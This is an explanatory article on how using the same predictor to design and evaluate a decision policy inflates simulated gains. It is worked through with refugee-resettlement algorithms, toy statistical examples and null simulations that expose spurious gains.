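# Reporting simulated gains honestly when one predictor both designs and evaluates an algorithm

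## Simulated gains and how one predictor comes to design and evaluate an algorithm

A simulated gain is an estimate of how much better an algorithm would do than current practice, made before anyone has used the algorithm. People make such estimates when they use past records to design a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each case. A policy might choose which discount to offer a customer, which treatment to give a patient or which city to send a refugee family to. Organisations want to know what a policy is worth before they adopt it, but field trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often estimate the benefit from the records alone. Many do so with the same statistical model that chose the actions, which tends to make the reported gain too high.

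### From past cases to a reported benefit

The work usually begins with records of past cases, each listing the characteristics of the case (x), the action someone took (a) and the outcome. An analyst uses these records to fit a predictor f, a model that estimates the outcome of any action for any case. In refugee resettlement, f(x, a) might be the estimated probability that a person with characteristics x finds work in city a.

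The analyst then builds the policy π by choosing the action with the best prediction for each new case:

π(x) = the action a for which f(x, a) is largest

When actions are scarce, for example because each city can take only so many families, an optimiser searches for the combination of assignments with the highest total predicted outcome.

Nobody has followed the policy yet, so its outcomes do not exist. To put a number on the benefit, the analyst takes the n new cases, looks up the prediction for the action that the policy chose in each, and averages:

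estimated value of π = (1/n) × [f(x₁, π(x₁)) + … + f(xₙ, π(xₙ))]

The simulated gain is this average minus the average outcome under current practice. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) called the calculation the direct method. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) calls it model-based evaluation, which describes it better. According to *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, estimating each option and taking the best one also underlies much of modern marketing, including pricing, personalised targeting and choosing which products to stock.

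The function f is both the design predictor, whose estimates the policy maximises, and the evaluation predictor, whose estimates supply the reported value. These could be different models. When they are the same, the policy is more likely to choose actions whose value f overestimates, and the evaluation repeats those overestimates. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias the winner's curse.

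Dudík and colleagues point out that model-based evaluation gives an estimate close to the truth whenever f approximates the true average outcome well. But they warn that the analyst fits f without knowing which policy it will be used to evaluate, so f may be accurate mainly for actions that the policy rarely takes.

### Why an ordinary test set does not settle the matter

A standard safeguard against overly optimistic results in machine learning is to set some cases aside, fit the model on the rest and check its predictions on the cases set aside. This works well for a predictor because every test case comes with the right answer.

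A test set does not contain all the outcomes needed to evaluate a new policy. Suppose an agency sent a refugee to Denver, where she had no job after 90 days, and the new policy would have sent her to Omaha. The test set includes her outcome in Denver, so we can use it to check f's prediction for Denver, but not its prediction for Omaha. Her outcome in Omaha is a counterfactual outcome, the result of an action that was not taken in her case. Dudík and colleagues give two everyday examples. A website learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisements it displayed but not whether the visitor would have clicked on others, and doctors see how patients fare on the treatment they received but not how they would have fared on the alternatives.

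The test set gives direct evidence about the new policy only in cases where the old decision matches the one the policy would make. With dozens of possible cities, few cases match. Model-based evaluation uses predictions for the rest, so an analyst can test f on fresh cases, find it accurate, and still have no direct evidence about the policy.

### Matching refugees to places

Refugee resettlement is a good example because two research groups published large simulated gains from assignment algorithms, and agencies went on to use the algorithms. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes the American system at the time. Nine agencies placed refugees in towns and cities where they had local offices. Placement officers chose the location before the refugees arrived, without interviewing them, based mostly on which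 offices had room. The agencies had to report whether each refugee was employed 90 days after arrival. That figure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the welfare that people care about.

The algorithm of Bansak and colleagues (2018) has three stages. The first stage, the predictor, is a separate model for each location, so the same trait can count for more in one place than in another. In Switzerland, for example, French-speaking African refugees gained more from their French in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones. The second stage combines individual predictions into a score for each family, the probability that at least one member finds work. If two adults have independent chances of 0.3 and 0.4 in some city, the family scores 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. The last stage assigns families to places to maximize the average score, while giving each place exactly as many cases as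 it received in reality.

For the American test, they fitted the models on refugees who arrived from 2011 to mid-2016 and applied them to 919 people who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 without family ties that dictated their placement. The employment rate was 34% under the actual assignment and 48% under the optimised one, a rise of about 41%. The Swiss test covered 888 people and measured employment at the end of the third calendar year. The rate was 15% under the actual assignment and 26% under the optimised one, a rise of about 73%. These are the gains of "roughly 40 to 70%" in the paper's abstract. While the 34% comes from counting people who had jobs, the 48% is an average of predictions made by the models that had chosen the places. The group has since confirmed this in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026),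 which describes the 2018 calculation as relying solely on the estimates that also determined the assignment.

Ahani, Andersson and colleagues built a similar tool, Annie MOORE, for the American agency HIAS, which began using it in May 2018 (*Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, 2021). Their predictor is a LASSO model, a regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero. They fitted it to 2,486 refugees who arrived between 2010 and 2016, then optimised the placement of the 2017 arrivals, 498 of whom were of working age. When the only restriction held each local office to the number of people it had actually received, the predicted number in work rose by 35%, from 157.93 to 213.02.

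They repeated the exercise under 30 combinations of constraints, and the published range of 22 to 38% covers most of them but leaves out the strictest. When every office had to receive families averaging at least three people, the gain fell to between 7 and 12% in four scenarios, and two more had no valid placement. The low figures are partly an artefact, because in those four runs the optimiser left 78 or 79 of the 329 cases unplaced, and unplaced people add nothing to the predicted total.

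The two groups also chose different baselines. Bansak's group compared predicted employment with observed employment, so a predictor that was too high or too low overall would have biased the reported gain in the same direction. Ahani's group compared predictions with predictions, which largely cancels that kind of bias. The choice can matter. A second model that Ahani's group tried, built from boosted decision trees, predicted only 142.96 jobs under the actual placements, about 10% below the 159 people who were in fact employed. Neither baseline removes errors specific to the places the optimiser picks.

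Ahani and colleagues state plainly that the outcomes they needed were missing. They called the optimisation "a meaningful counterfactual exercise" because the LASSO model predicted 157.93 jobs, very close to the real 159. That agreement is evidence of the model's accuracy, but only for the places where staff had sent people. All 55 extra jobs belong to refugees whom the optimiser moved, and the file contains no outcome for any of them in the new place.

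The distinction between predicted and actual gains soon became less clear outside the technical papers. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the research centre behind the first algorithm, wrote that algorithmic placement made the typical refugee "more than twice as likely to find a job" as in the historical record. That claim was based on the median *predicted* probability of finding a job, which rose from about 25% to 50% in a simulation run before the algorithm had placed anyone.

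The 2018 paper was more careful, stating that the algorithm had not been tested prospectively and that a randomised trial would be the ideal test. According to Stanford HAI, Switzerland has been running such a trial since 2020, in which roughly half of the asylum seekers in the pilot receive a recommendation from the tool, now called GeoMatch. The goal is employment after three years, so results are slow to arrive. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, an undated account of the tool's use, lists the Swiss outcomes as not yet ready for analysis. Meanwhile, Bastani and colleagues (2026) argued that the method behind the simulated figures can report large gains where none exist, and Bansak and colleagues (2026) replied with estimates from observed outcomes that were broadly as large as the original ones.

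### How common the practice is

To find out whether refugee matching was unusual, Bastani and colleagues surveyed a decade of papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, a leading journal of operations and business research. Their search returned 875 papers, which they screened down to 111. Of those, 55 reported how much a data-driven policy would improve on the existing one. All but two of the 55 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same predictor to design and evaluate the policy.

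A large number of the papers gave no reason for trusting the result. The others offered one or more of four:

- the predictor was accurate on a test set, stable when refitted on part of the data, and well calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time;
- the past decisions were random, so that people who received different actions were comparable;
- the type of model was flexible enough to capture the true relationship;
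- the authors had split the data and trained one model to design the policy and another to evaluate it.

Bastani and colleagues constructed examples in which all four conditions hold and the reported gain is still spurious. The argument for relying on these conditions is plausible. If the old assignments were random and the predictor is accurate, or if the model is flexible enough to contain the truth, the predictor's estimates for actions not taken should be nearly unbiased. If the evaluation predictor was trained on a separate sample, its errors should also be unrelated to the policy's choices. Bastani and colleagues dispute the first part of this argument.

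Their survey covers one journal and measures how often authors use the method. It doesn't measure the error in any of the 53 results, some of which may be nearly right. Researchers also have a practical reason to use the method. Estimates based on observed outcomes require the probability of each past decision, and they become very noisy when there are dozens of possible actions. Model-based estimates are smooth and precise in the same situation, whether or not they are correct.

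### Tracing where a predictor enters

Anyone reporting a simulated gain, or checking someone else's, can start by listing every step of the method that uses a predictor, including those before the final evaluation.

| Step | What to ask | Answer for refugee matching |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Did a model produce any of the outcomes that the predictor learned from? | No. The labels record whether people had jobs. |
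| Filtering | Did a model's scores decide which cases entered the data? | No. Ahani and colleagues dropped refugees with family ties, by a fixed rule. |
| Tuning | Which scores, on which cases, fixed the model's settings? | Ahani and colleagues used predictive accuracy within the training cases. |
| Choice among versions | Which scores, on which cases, picked the final version? | Ahani and colleagues preferred LASSO to boosted trees after comparing both on the 2017 arrivals. |
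| Optimisation | Which estimates did the policy maximise? | Predicted probabilities of employment. |
| Evaluation | Which estimates or outcomes produced the reported gain? | The same predicted probabilities. |

Filtering training data with a predictor is easy to overlook, because it happens long before evaluation. In machine translation, developers use trained metrics, which are models that predict how good a translation is, both to select training examples and to score finished systems. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) compared translation systems trained on data selected by different metrics. Each system did better on the metric that selected its data and on related metrics. For example, the systems trained on data selected by XCOMET-QE, which scores a translation without comparing it to a reference text, did best on XCOMET-REF, the version that uses one. The improvement over randomly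 chosen data was probably real, since most metrics showed it, including simple ones that count matching words. But the scores could not show which filter worked best.

A list like this can turn up three different faults, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

One is reused data, where the same cases help to build or select the policy and then to evaluate it, so their chance patterns count twice. Ahani's group used the 2017 arrivals to help choose their predictor, then computed the gain on the same people. With only two serious candidates the harm is probably small, but it grows with the number of versions someone tries. The remedy is to evaluate the policy on held-out data, cases that played no part in building, tuning or selecting it.

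New cases do not help, however, if the evaluation still uses the design predictor, or a closely related one, to estimate outcomes. The 919 refugees in the 2018 study arrived after the training period, and their records were not used to fit the models. Yet those records supplied only the 34%, and the 48% came entirely from the predictor. A closely related predictor can be hard to recognise. Ahani's group drew new samples from their training data, refitted the LASSO model on each and scored the same placements again. For almost all scenarios the results stayed within 2% of the original, which they took as a sign that estimation error had not inflated the gains. But the refitted models were of the same type and were trained on the same refugees, so they could easily share the original's mistakes. In such cases the evaluation needs observed outcomes, which can show that the predictor is wrong.

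The last fault is that the proxy may miss part of the welfare it stands for, even if the predictor is perfect. In the 2017 placements, HIAS staff had sent about 12% of cases to offices that lacked some support the family needed, most often support in its language. When the optimiser was not required to meet such needs, the share rose to 21%, and the predicted gain in employment was three percentage points higher than when it was. Other losses do not appear in employment data. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's use in the Netherlands and concluded that it leaves refugees and reception officers less able to contest a placement, which they regard as a threat to refugees' dignity and self-determination. Testing that conclusion requires other evidence, such as what refugees report about their placements or how often they move away.

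## Why optimising a predictor makes its own estimates too high

When someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high. This happens even when every estimate is right on average, so the simplest example has only random errors.

### Chance errors among equal options

Suppose a group of refugees would do equally well in any of ten cities, so each city's true effect on employment is zero. An analyst estimates the ten effects from limited data, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimate for a randomly chosen city would be right on average, but if the analyst picks the city with the highest estimate, the reported gain averages about 7.7 points even though the true gain is still zero.

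Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out this bias for up to ten options. With ten, it is 1.54 times the standard deviation of the errors. The same calculation extends to longer lists:

| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 |

Each extra option adds less than the one before, but there is no ceiling.

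Fresh data removes the bias. If the analyst collects a new sample for only the winning city and re-estimates its effect, the new estimate averages zero, because the new errors did not influence the choice. It is still noisy, but as likely to be too low as too high. If the analyst instead collects new samples for all ten cities and again reports the highest estimate, the 7.7-point bias returns.

The upward bias does not require the options to be equally good or the errors to be normal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which compares W, the option with the highest estimate, with B, the truly best option. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most B's. W's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates do not affect which option is truly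 best, so W's error must average zero or more.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, the highest bidder is probably the one that most overestimated the oil, and it tends to lose money. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1971 paper by Capen and colleagues. They also call the bias an instance of regression to the mean, in which extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, studied the same effect in managers' decisions, and Smith and Winkler later named it the optimizer's curse.

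The bias is largest when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. As the gap widens, the best option is chosen more often and the bias shrinks, because the estimate of an option that would be chosen regardless of estimation error is unbiased. The bias shrinks more slowly than their original article reported, because the simulation contained an error. In the corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007), a gap of one standard deviation leaves a bias of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

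The bias also depends on whether the errors are correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is too high only half of the time and the bias disappears. A predictor that overrates every city equally therefore does not mislead the optimiser about which city to pick. The bias comes from errors specific to a city, or to a combination of person and city.

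### The choice and the reported value

A choice can be sensible even when the estimate attached to it is too high, as Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse*. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use an example to separate the error in the estimate from the loss due to the choice. Suppose the chosen option has an estimate of 9 and a true value of 4, while the best option has a true value of 6. The estimate is 5 above the chosen option's true value and 3 above the best option's. The difference, 2, is the regret, which is the loss from not having chosen the best option. For a simulated gain, the relevant error is 5, because the organisation will use the policy it chose.

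The choice itself can also be worse when the predictor's errors are much larger for some options than for others. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a language model generates N answers and the system keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. In a simulation, the researchers chose N using a predictor's uncorrected estimates. This worked well while the predictor's error was small. When they raised the error further, the rule chose the largest N allowed in every repetition and always did worse than generating a single answer. Two rules that corrected the estimates kept their gains.

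A policy makes a choice for every person, and each choice contributes an estimate that is too high on average, so the errors do not cancel over thousands of people. Gelman's post discusses a paper he published in 2007 with Rogard and Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler, in which a decision-maker similarly picks whichever of two options looks better in each group of cases and then averages over the groups.

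*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, simulated choosing the best action for each item when no item had a best action of its own. The estimated benefit was 0.125 with 80 items and 0.128 with 1,200, and the confidence interval excluded zero in every run. The larger evaluation only made the false benefit look more certain. In the paper's real data, choosing the actions on one round of measurements and scoring them on another reduced the estimated benefit from 0.101 to 0.056.

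### The predictor's error at the chosen actions

Chance is only one source of error. To cover the others, let q(x, a) be the true average outcome of action a for people with characteristics x, and let r(x, a) = f(x, a) − q(x, a) be the predictor's error. Then, for any policy π and any predictor f:

bias of model-based evaluation = average of r(x, π(x)) over the new cases

Dudík and colleagues derive this for the direct method. The formula also applies when f is a separate evaluation predictor, with r as that predictor's error. If the baseline is also a prediction, as it was for Ahani's group, the bias of the gain is this average minus the average error over the old actions.

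A test set measures the predictor's average error over past actions, which can differ greatly from its average error over the actions a new policy chooses. Suppose the predictor is exact except for one kind of placement, where its estimate is 20 percentage points too high, and staff made that placement in 2% of past cases. The average error on past data is 0.4 points, which few analysts would notice. A policy that follows the highest predictions might make the same placement in 40% of new cases, and its estimated employment rate would then be 8 points too high.

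The possible bias grows with the number of actions. If past placements were random and equally likely across k cities, the policy's preferred placements made up only 1/k of the past data. In the worst case, all of the predictor's error falls on those placements, and the bias is √k times the root mean squared error on past placements. With 43 cities, a typical error of 3 points could mean a bias of almost 20 points. The errors need not be concentrated this way, but choosing placements for their high predictions makes it more likely that they are.

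If the same predictor estimates both the baseline and the new value, and the optimiser can keep the old placements, the predicted total for the placements it chooses is at least as high as for the old ones. The simulated gain therefore cannot be negative, even for a policy that would do harm.

If the errors come only from noise in the training data, an evaluation predictor trained on separate data removes the bias, just as a new sample did for the ten cities. Bastani and colleagues (2026) used two small examples, which an analyst can work through by hand, to examine what happens when the errors are systematic and a second predictor of the same type repeats them.

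### A straight line fitted to a bent curve

In the first example, the action is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The benefit rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at t = 0.9, then drops steadily to 0 at t = 1. Past doses were random and spread evenly over the range, and the analyst has unlimited, noise-free data.

The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, f(t) = βt. Least squares gives β = (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The line is highest at t = 1, so the policy chooses that dose. The predicted benefit there is 0.95, but the true benefit is 0. Since the random doses had an average benefit of 0.5, the analyst reports a gain of 0.45 for a policy that would lose 0.5.

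The mean squared error of the line is only 0.0325, because the line is badly wrong only over the last tenth of the range. Moving the peak closer to the edge, to 0.99, reduces the mean squared error to about 0.0033 and raises the predicted benefit at t = 1 to 0.995. The error on past data is then about ten times smaller, but the reported value is further from the truth.

Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed one because their example has only one dimension, which leaves little room for prediction error. A linear model of refugee employment has dozens of cities and many personal characteristics. It will overestimate some combinations of person and city and underestimate others, so the optimiser can select the overestimated ones even without a sudden drop.

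### A penalty that splits one effect in two

A more flexible model would have found the peak. But flexible models need regularisation, a penalty on complexity that stops them from fitting noise, and Bastani and colleagues' other example shows that this penalty can cause the same problem.

A random draw sent nearly all past refugees to city B and the rest to city A. Each refugee has one characteristic, a score x that follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is bx plus noise in both cities, with b above zero. People with high scores do better, but they do equally well in A and B, so no policy can improve the average.

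Let t be 1 for city B and 0 for city A. The analyst fits a linear model with terms t, x and tx. The tx term allows the effect of x to differ between the cities. The true coefficients are 0, b and 0, so the model family includes the true model.

Because t is 1 for almost everyone, x and tx are almost identical in the data. The records establish that the two coefficients add up to b, but say little about how to divide b between them. Ridge regression settles the matter with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. Putting all of b on x costs b², while giving each term b/2 costs only b²/2, so the fit divides it evenly:

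f(x, t) = (b/2)x + (b/2)tx

For city B this gives bx, which is right. For city A it gives only bx/2. A refugee with x = −1 has a true outcome of −b in either city, but the prediction is −b in B and −b/2 in A. The policy therefore sends everyone with a negative score to A and everyone else to B. Averaging the predictions gives:

b/√(2π) − b/(2√(2π)) = b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b

The positive term comes from the people in B and the negative one from the people in A. The true average is zero, so the whole 0.2b is spurious. The mistake barely increases the predictor's error on past data. If 1% of refugees went to A, the wrong coefficients there add about 0.0025b² to the mean squared error.

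The size of the false gain depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose a share s of past refugees went to A and the analyst minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. With unlimited data and small s and λ, the coefficient on tx is about λb/(s + 2λ). If s is 1%, the false gain is about 0.18b when λ is 0.05 and about 0.03b when λ is 0.001. Analysts usually relax the penalty as their data grow, so the false gain shrinks if the share of refugees sent to A stays fixed.

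Bastani and colleagues agree that the bias disappears in the long run when the model family contains the truth. In their theorem, the bias persists because A's share shrinks as the dataset grows. The predictor's error on past data then goes to zero and new samples give the same coefficients, yet the false gain stays above b/(3√(2π)), or about 0.13b. They argue that real datasets behave similarly because detailed records always contain rare combinations, such as an uncommon country of origin in a small city. They regard medium-sized datasets as the most dangerous because they are large enough to train an accurate predictor but too small to check the policy against observed outcomes.

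### What the four defences secure

Researchers in the *Management Science* survey defended their results by citing the predictor's accuracy, stability and calibration, or their use of random past decisions, a flexible model or split data. Each is useful, but for a narrower purpose.

If a predictor is accurate on a test set, its estimate of the old policy's value is reliable, and so is its estimate for any new policy that takes the same actions for the same kinds of people in similar proportions. The predictors in both examples are accurate in this way, and refitting them on new data gives nearly the same predictors. This stability rules out large chance errors, but a predictor can still make the same error every time it is refitted.

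A calibration check can catch a large error that covers many past cases, but averaging within each group of predictions can hide a rare one. The straight line with its peak at 0.9 would fail an ordinary calibration plot, although Bastani and colleagues reason that a highly accurate model is automatically well calibrated. Among the highest tenth of its predictions, the average prediction is 0.90 and the average outcome is 0.50. With the peak at 0.99, the gap in that group shrinks to about 0.04, which is easy to miss. In the ridge example, the few people in A hardly affect the plot.

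Making past decisions at random removes a separate source of bias, which comes from how staff chose who received which action. Both examples have random assignment with known probabilities. However, randomisation does not make the fitted line bend or increase the number of refugees in city A.

A rich enough model family would fix the straight-line example. More generally, such a family ensures that errors vanish once there are plenty of data on every action for every kind of person and the penalty has become negligible. In the ridge example, the family is rich enough but there are too few data. Dropping the penalty would make the estimates unbiased, but with so few people in A, the coefficients would vary widely from one sample to the next. Using separate samples for design and evaluation would then give a value that is right on average but too variable to be of much use in any single study.

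Splitting the data prevents the design predictor's chance errors from reappearing in the evaluation. Of the 53 papers in the survey that used model-based evaluation, only four trained the evaluation model on separate data. However, splitting does not remove errors that both predictors share. In the straight-line example, both halves of the data give the same line and the same false value of 0.95. In the ridge example, the fits to both samples divide b evenly, so the evaluation predictor gives the same 0.2b.

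Splitting the data for only part of the process can make the overestimate worse. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested refitting the outcome model on separate data while keeping a policy learned from all the data. Optimism increased in all eight main settings, even though the estimator included a correction from observed outcomes.

Even combined, the defences do not guarantee unbiased estimates for the actions that the policy chooses.

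### When the bias vanishes or turns negative

The simplest safe case is a choice between a few options that apply to everyone, such as two versions of a web page. A randomised test gives an unbiased estimate of each option's average outcome, so a fresh sample can be used to estimate the winner's without bias. Large true differences between options also help. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate performed best when one option beat the other by 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome, but estimates from split data did better when the options were equal.

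For policies that treat people differently, *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines a stricter form of calibration that would be enough. A predictor is decision calibrated if the loss a decision-maker computes from its predictions equals the loss she will incur, for every decision rule in a given set. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the definition to allow a small margin of error. In the notation used above, the average of r(x, π(x)) is then close to zero for every policy in the set. In that work, the outcome is the same whatever the decision-maker does, as when a doctor predicts whether a patient has a disease, so the condition can be checked against past records. With refugees, the outcome depends on the placement, and most of the outcomes needed to check the condition are missing.

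Smith and Winkler proposed another remedy, which is to use Bayesian estimates. If the true effects in the ten cities did vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the estimation error, the highest raw estimate would average 10.9 points, while the true effect in that city would average 5.4. Half of the variance in the estimates would be noise, so a Bayesian analyst would halve each estimate and report an average of 5.4 for the highest, which is right on average even after picking the winner. This depends on knowing how much the true effects vary. An analyst who believed their standard deviation was 2.5 points would shrink the estimates to a fifth and report an average of 2.2, far below the truth.

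Bansak and colleagues (2026) think something like this protected their refugee results. One of their models is Bayesian, and the other, an ensemble of small decision trees, has several restraints that pull extreme predictions towards the average. If a model detects enough of the differences between cities to find good placements but understates their size, the true gain can exceed the predicted one. When they re-examined their 2018 models on a year of arrivals, the predicted gain was 13.2 points, and three estimates that used observed outcomes ranged from 9.6 to 14.2. When they pooled the small locations, the predicted gain was 12.5 points, and the other estimates ranged from 14.6 to 17.7. These results are evidence against a large upward bias, but most of the confidence intervals are more than 19 points wide, so a moderate bias in either direction remains possible.

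The baseline can also reverse the sign of the bias. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, studied developers who choose the best of several language models on a set of test questions, train it further and then measure the improvement on the same questions. The chosen model's original score includes some good luck. Because the developers subtract that score, the improvement tends to look smaller than it is, by 1.07 to 1.75 percentage points in their experiments. They also show that the bias can still be positive in some cases. In the refugee studies, placement officers produced the baseline without choosing it for its score, so it does not offset the bias in this way.

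Cross-validation can also give estimates that are too low. It repeatedly builds a policy on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) note in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that each of these policies learns from fewer cases than the final one and so tends to perform worse.

Regularisation can thus raise or lower a simulated gain. In the ridge example it created a false difference between cities, while Bansak and colleagues suggest that it shrank real differences in their data. Which effect is larger depends on how much there is to gain from matching people to places. If there is nothing to gain, a model cannot understate the benefit, and any gain it predicts is false.

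## Running the whole method on data where no gain is possible

A null simulation measures how large a gain a method estimates when no gain is possible. The analyst runs the whole method on artificial data in which no policy can do better than the existing one, so any estimated gain is false. The test needs no new field data, and a team that has computed a simulated gain already has most of the code.

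### Making data with nothing to gain

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the real cases, or draw artificial ones with the same mix of characteristics, and assign them to actions in the same proportions as in the historical records.
2. Generate outcomes from a formula in which the case and the action each have an effect but their combination has none.
3. Give each action the same capacity as in the real application.
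4. Run the whole method, including tuning, the choice among versions, optimisation and evaluation.
5. Record the gain it reports, and repeat with new random draws.

Some cities can still be better than others in these data, and some people can still be likelier to find work. But nobody does especially well in a particular city, which is what a matching algorithm looks for. Bastani and colleagues use this formula for refugees:

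chance of work = ½ × person effect + ½ × city effect

Both effects lie between 0 and 1, so their average is always a valid probability. Suppose two refugees have person effects of 0.5 and 0.3, and two cities with room for one person each have effects of 0.4 and 0.2. If the first refugee goes to the first city, the two chances of work are 0.45 and 0.25. If the refugees swap, both chances are 0.35, so the expected number of jobs is 0.70 either way. The same is true for any number of people, because the person effects have the same total wherever people go, and each city's effect counts once for every place it fills.

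It is easy to leave a real gain in the data by accident. If the better cities have spare room, an algorithm can raise employment by filling them, so each city's capacity must match the number of people it received. Where there are no capacity limits, as when a shop chooses a discount for each customer, the outcomes should not depend on the action.

The effects must also be additive on the scale that the analyst totals. Many analysts would simulate who finds work with a logistic regression, which adds effects on the log-odds scale. Suppose a good city doubles everyone's odds of finding work. Someone with a 50% chance rises to 67%, while someone with a 10% chance rises to 18%. Sending the first person there instead of the second produces a real gain of about 8 points.

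Families cause a similar problem. Both refugee research groups placed whole families, but Bastani's formula assumes that people move one at a time. If each adult's chance of work is 20 percentage points higher in one city than in another, giving that city's last family slot to a family with four adults rather than a family with one adds 0.6 expected jobs. The analyst wrote the formula, so they can use it to calculate the true gain of any assignment. If the true gain is not zero, the data need fixing.

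### The refugee experiment

Bastani and colleagues modelled their artificial data on the American part of the 2018 refugee study. They drew each refugee's age, gender, education, English, country of origin, arrival date and placement restrictions from the frequencies published with that study. They then assigned the refugees at random to 43 places in the published proportions.

They chose city effects that resemble the real differences in employment between places. In their formula, these effects give employment rates a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across places. They also gave "free" cases, the refugees without placement restrictions, a better chance of work. In the original data, 34% of the test group, who were all free cases, had jobs, compared with 23% of the mixed training group.

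They trained predictors on 33,000 refugees and used them to place 1,000 new free cases. They tried three families of model:

- a LASSO logit, which is one regression for all places with terms for combinations of person and place, similar to the model Ahani's group used;
- honest random forests, one for each place, which average many decision trees and use separate parts of the data to form groups of cases and to estimate the outcomes in each group;
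- gradient-boosted trees, again one set for each place, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, as in the 2018 study.

The 2018 study's method, which uses boosted trees both to choose the places and to evaluate those choices, produced a reported gain of around 60%. On a baseline of 34%, that is a false gain of about 20 percentage points in employment. The original study had claimed a 41% gain for refugees in the United States. The LASSO and the honest forests also produced false gains, which Bastani and colleagues call moderate. All three predictors were well calibrated and fairly accurate on test data, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem.

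The size of the training set helps to explain this. The 33,000 refugees were spread over 43 places, or about 770 per place. Only 28% were free cases, so a typical place had about 215 training cases like the people the algorithm would assign, and small places had far fewer. When each place has its own model, chance differences between the models look like differences in where each kind of person does well. When capacities are fixed, an error specific to one kind of person affects the assignment, but one that raises a place's predictions equally for everyone does not.

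For each family, the experiment repeated the assignment and evaluation 250 times, each time with a new test group but the same predictor, fitted to the first training set. The spread of the 250 results therefore reflects chance variation in the test group but not in the training data. Anyone adapting the procedure should also redraw the training data and refit the predictor in at least some runs.

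The artificial refugees also differ from real ones because Bastani and colleagues drew each characteristic independently, which made a refugee's education unrelated to her country of origin. Real characteristics are correlated, and this changes how many rare combinations a predictor has to handle. A team with access to the original records can avoid this problem by keeping the real people's characteristics and simulating only their outcomes.

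### How widely the unbiased estimates scattered

Bastani and colleagues also evaluated each assignment with IPW, which uses only the refugees whose random placement matched the algorithm's choice. These estimates centred on the true gain of zero for all three families, but individual estimates varied too much to be useful. If the 43 places were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 test refugees would match.

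The paper shows the scatter in histograms. A rough calculation from the design, with 43 places, 1,000 refugees and an employment rate of 34%, gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points, or 36% of the baseline. About one estimate in twenty would then show a gain or loss of more than 70% when the true gain is zero. Reducing the standard error to 5% of the baseline would take about 50,000 refugees in the test set, which is more than the whole training set.

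An honest estimate from a single test group therefore could not have exposed the false 60%. The null simulation can, because the analyst knows the true answer in advance and can repeat the simulation as often as needed. It is also a good way to test other evaluation methods, since it shows both their bias and their noise.

### Evaluating with bootstrapped predictors

Ahani's group had tried to rule out the winner's curse by refitting their model on resampled training data and scoring the same placements again. Bastani and colleagues tested this defence too. They created 250 bootstrapped datasets by drawing 33,000 cases for each, with replacement, from the original training data, so each dataset repeated some cases and omitted about 37%. They trained a new predictor on each dataset and used it to evaluate an assignment they had chosen with the original predictor.

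| Model family | False gain when the design predictor evaluates | False gain when bootstrapped predictors evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO logit | Moderate | At least as large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone here, but sizeable errors in both directions in other set-ups |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Extreme, around 60% | Smaller, but still large |

The ten equal cities from the previous section show why resampling may not help. The analyst picked the city with the highest estimate, which was 7.7 points too high on average. If she resamples the same records to estimate that city's effect again, she reuses the people whose records produced the error. The new estimates therefore vary around the old one rather than the true effect, and their average is still 7.7 points too high.

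More flexible models can lose part of the error because they group the cases differently in each resampled dataset. This may be why the bias fell for the forests and the boosted trees. The LASSO's formula also could not represent how refugees' characteristics affected employment in the artificial data, and Bastani and colleagues think it therefore made much the same mistakes every time.

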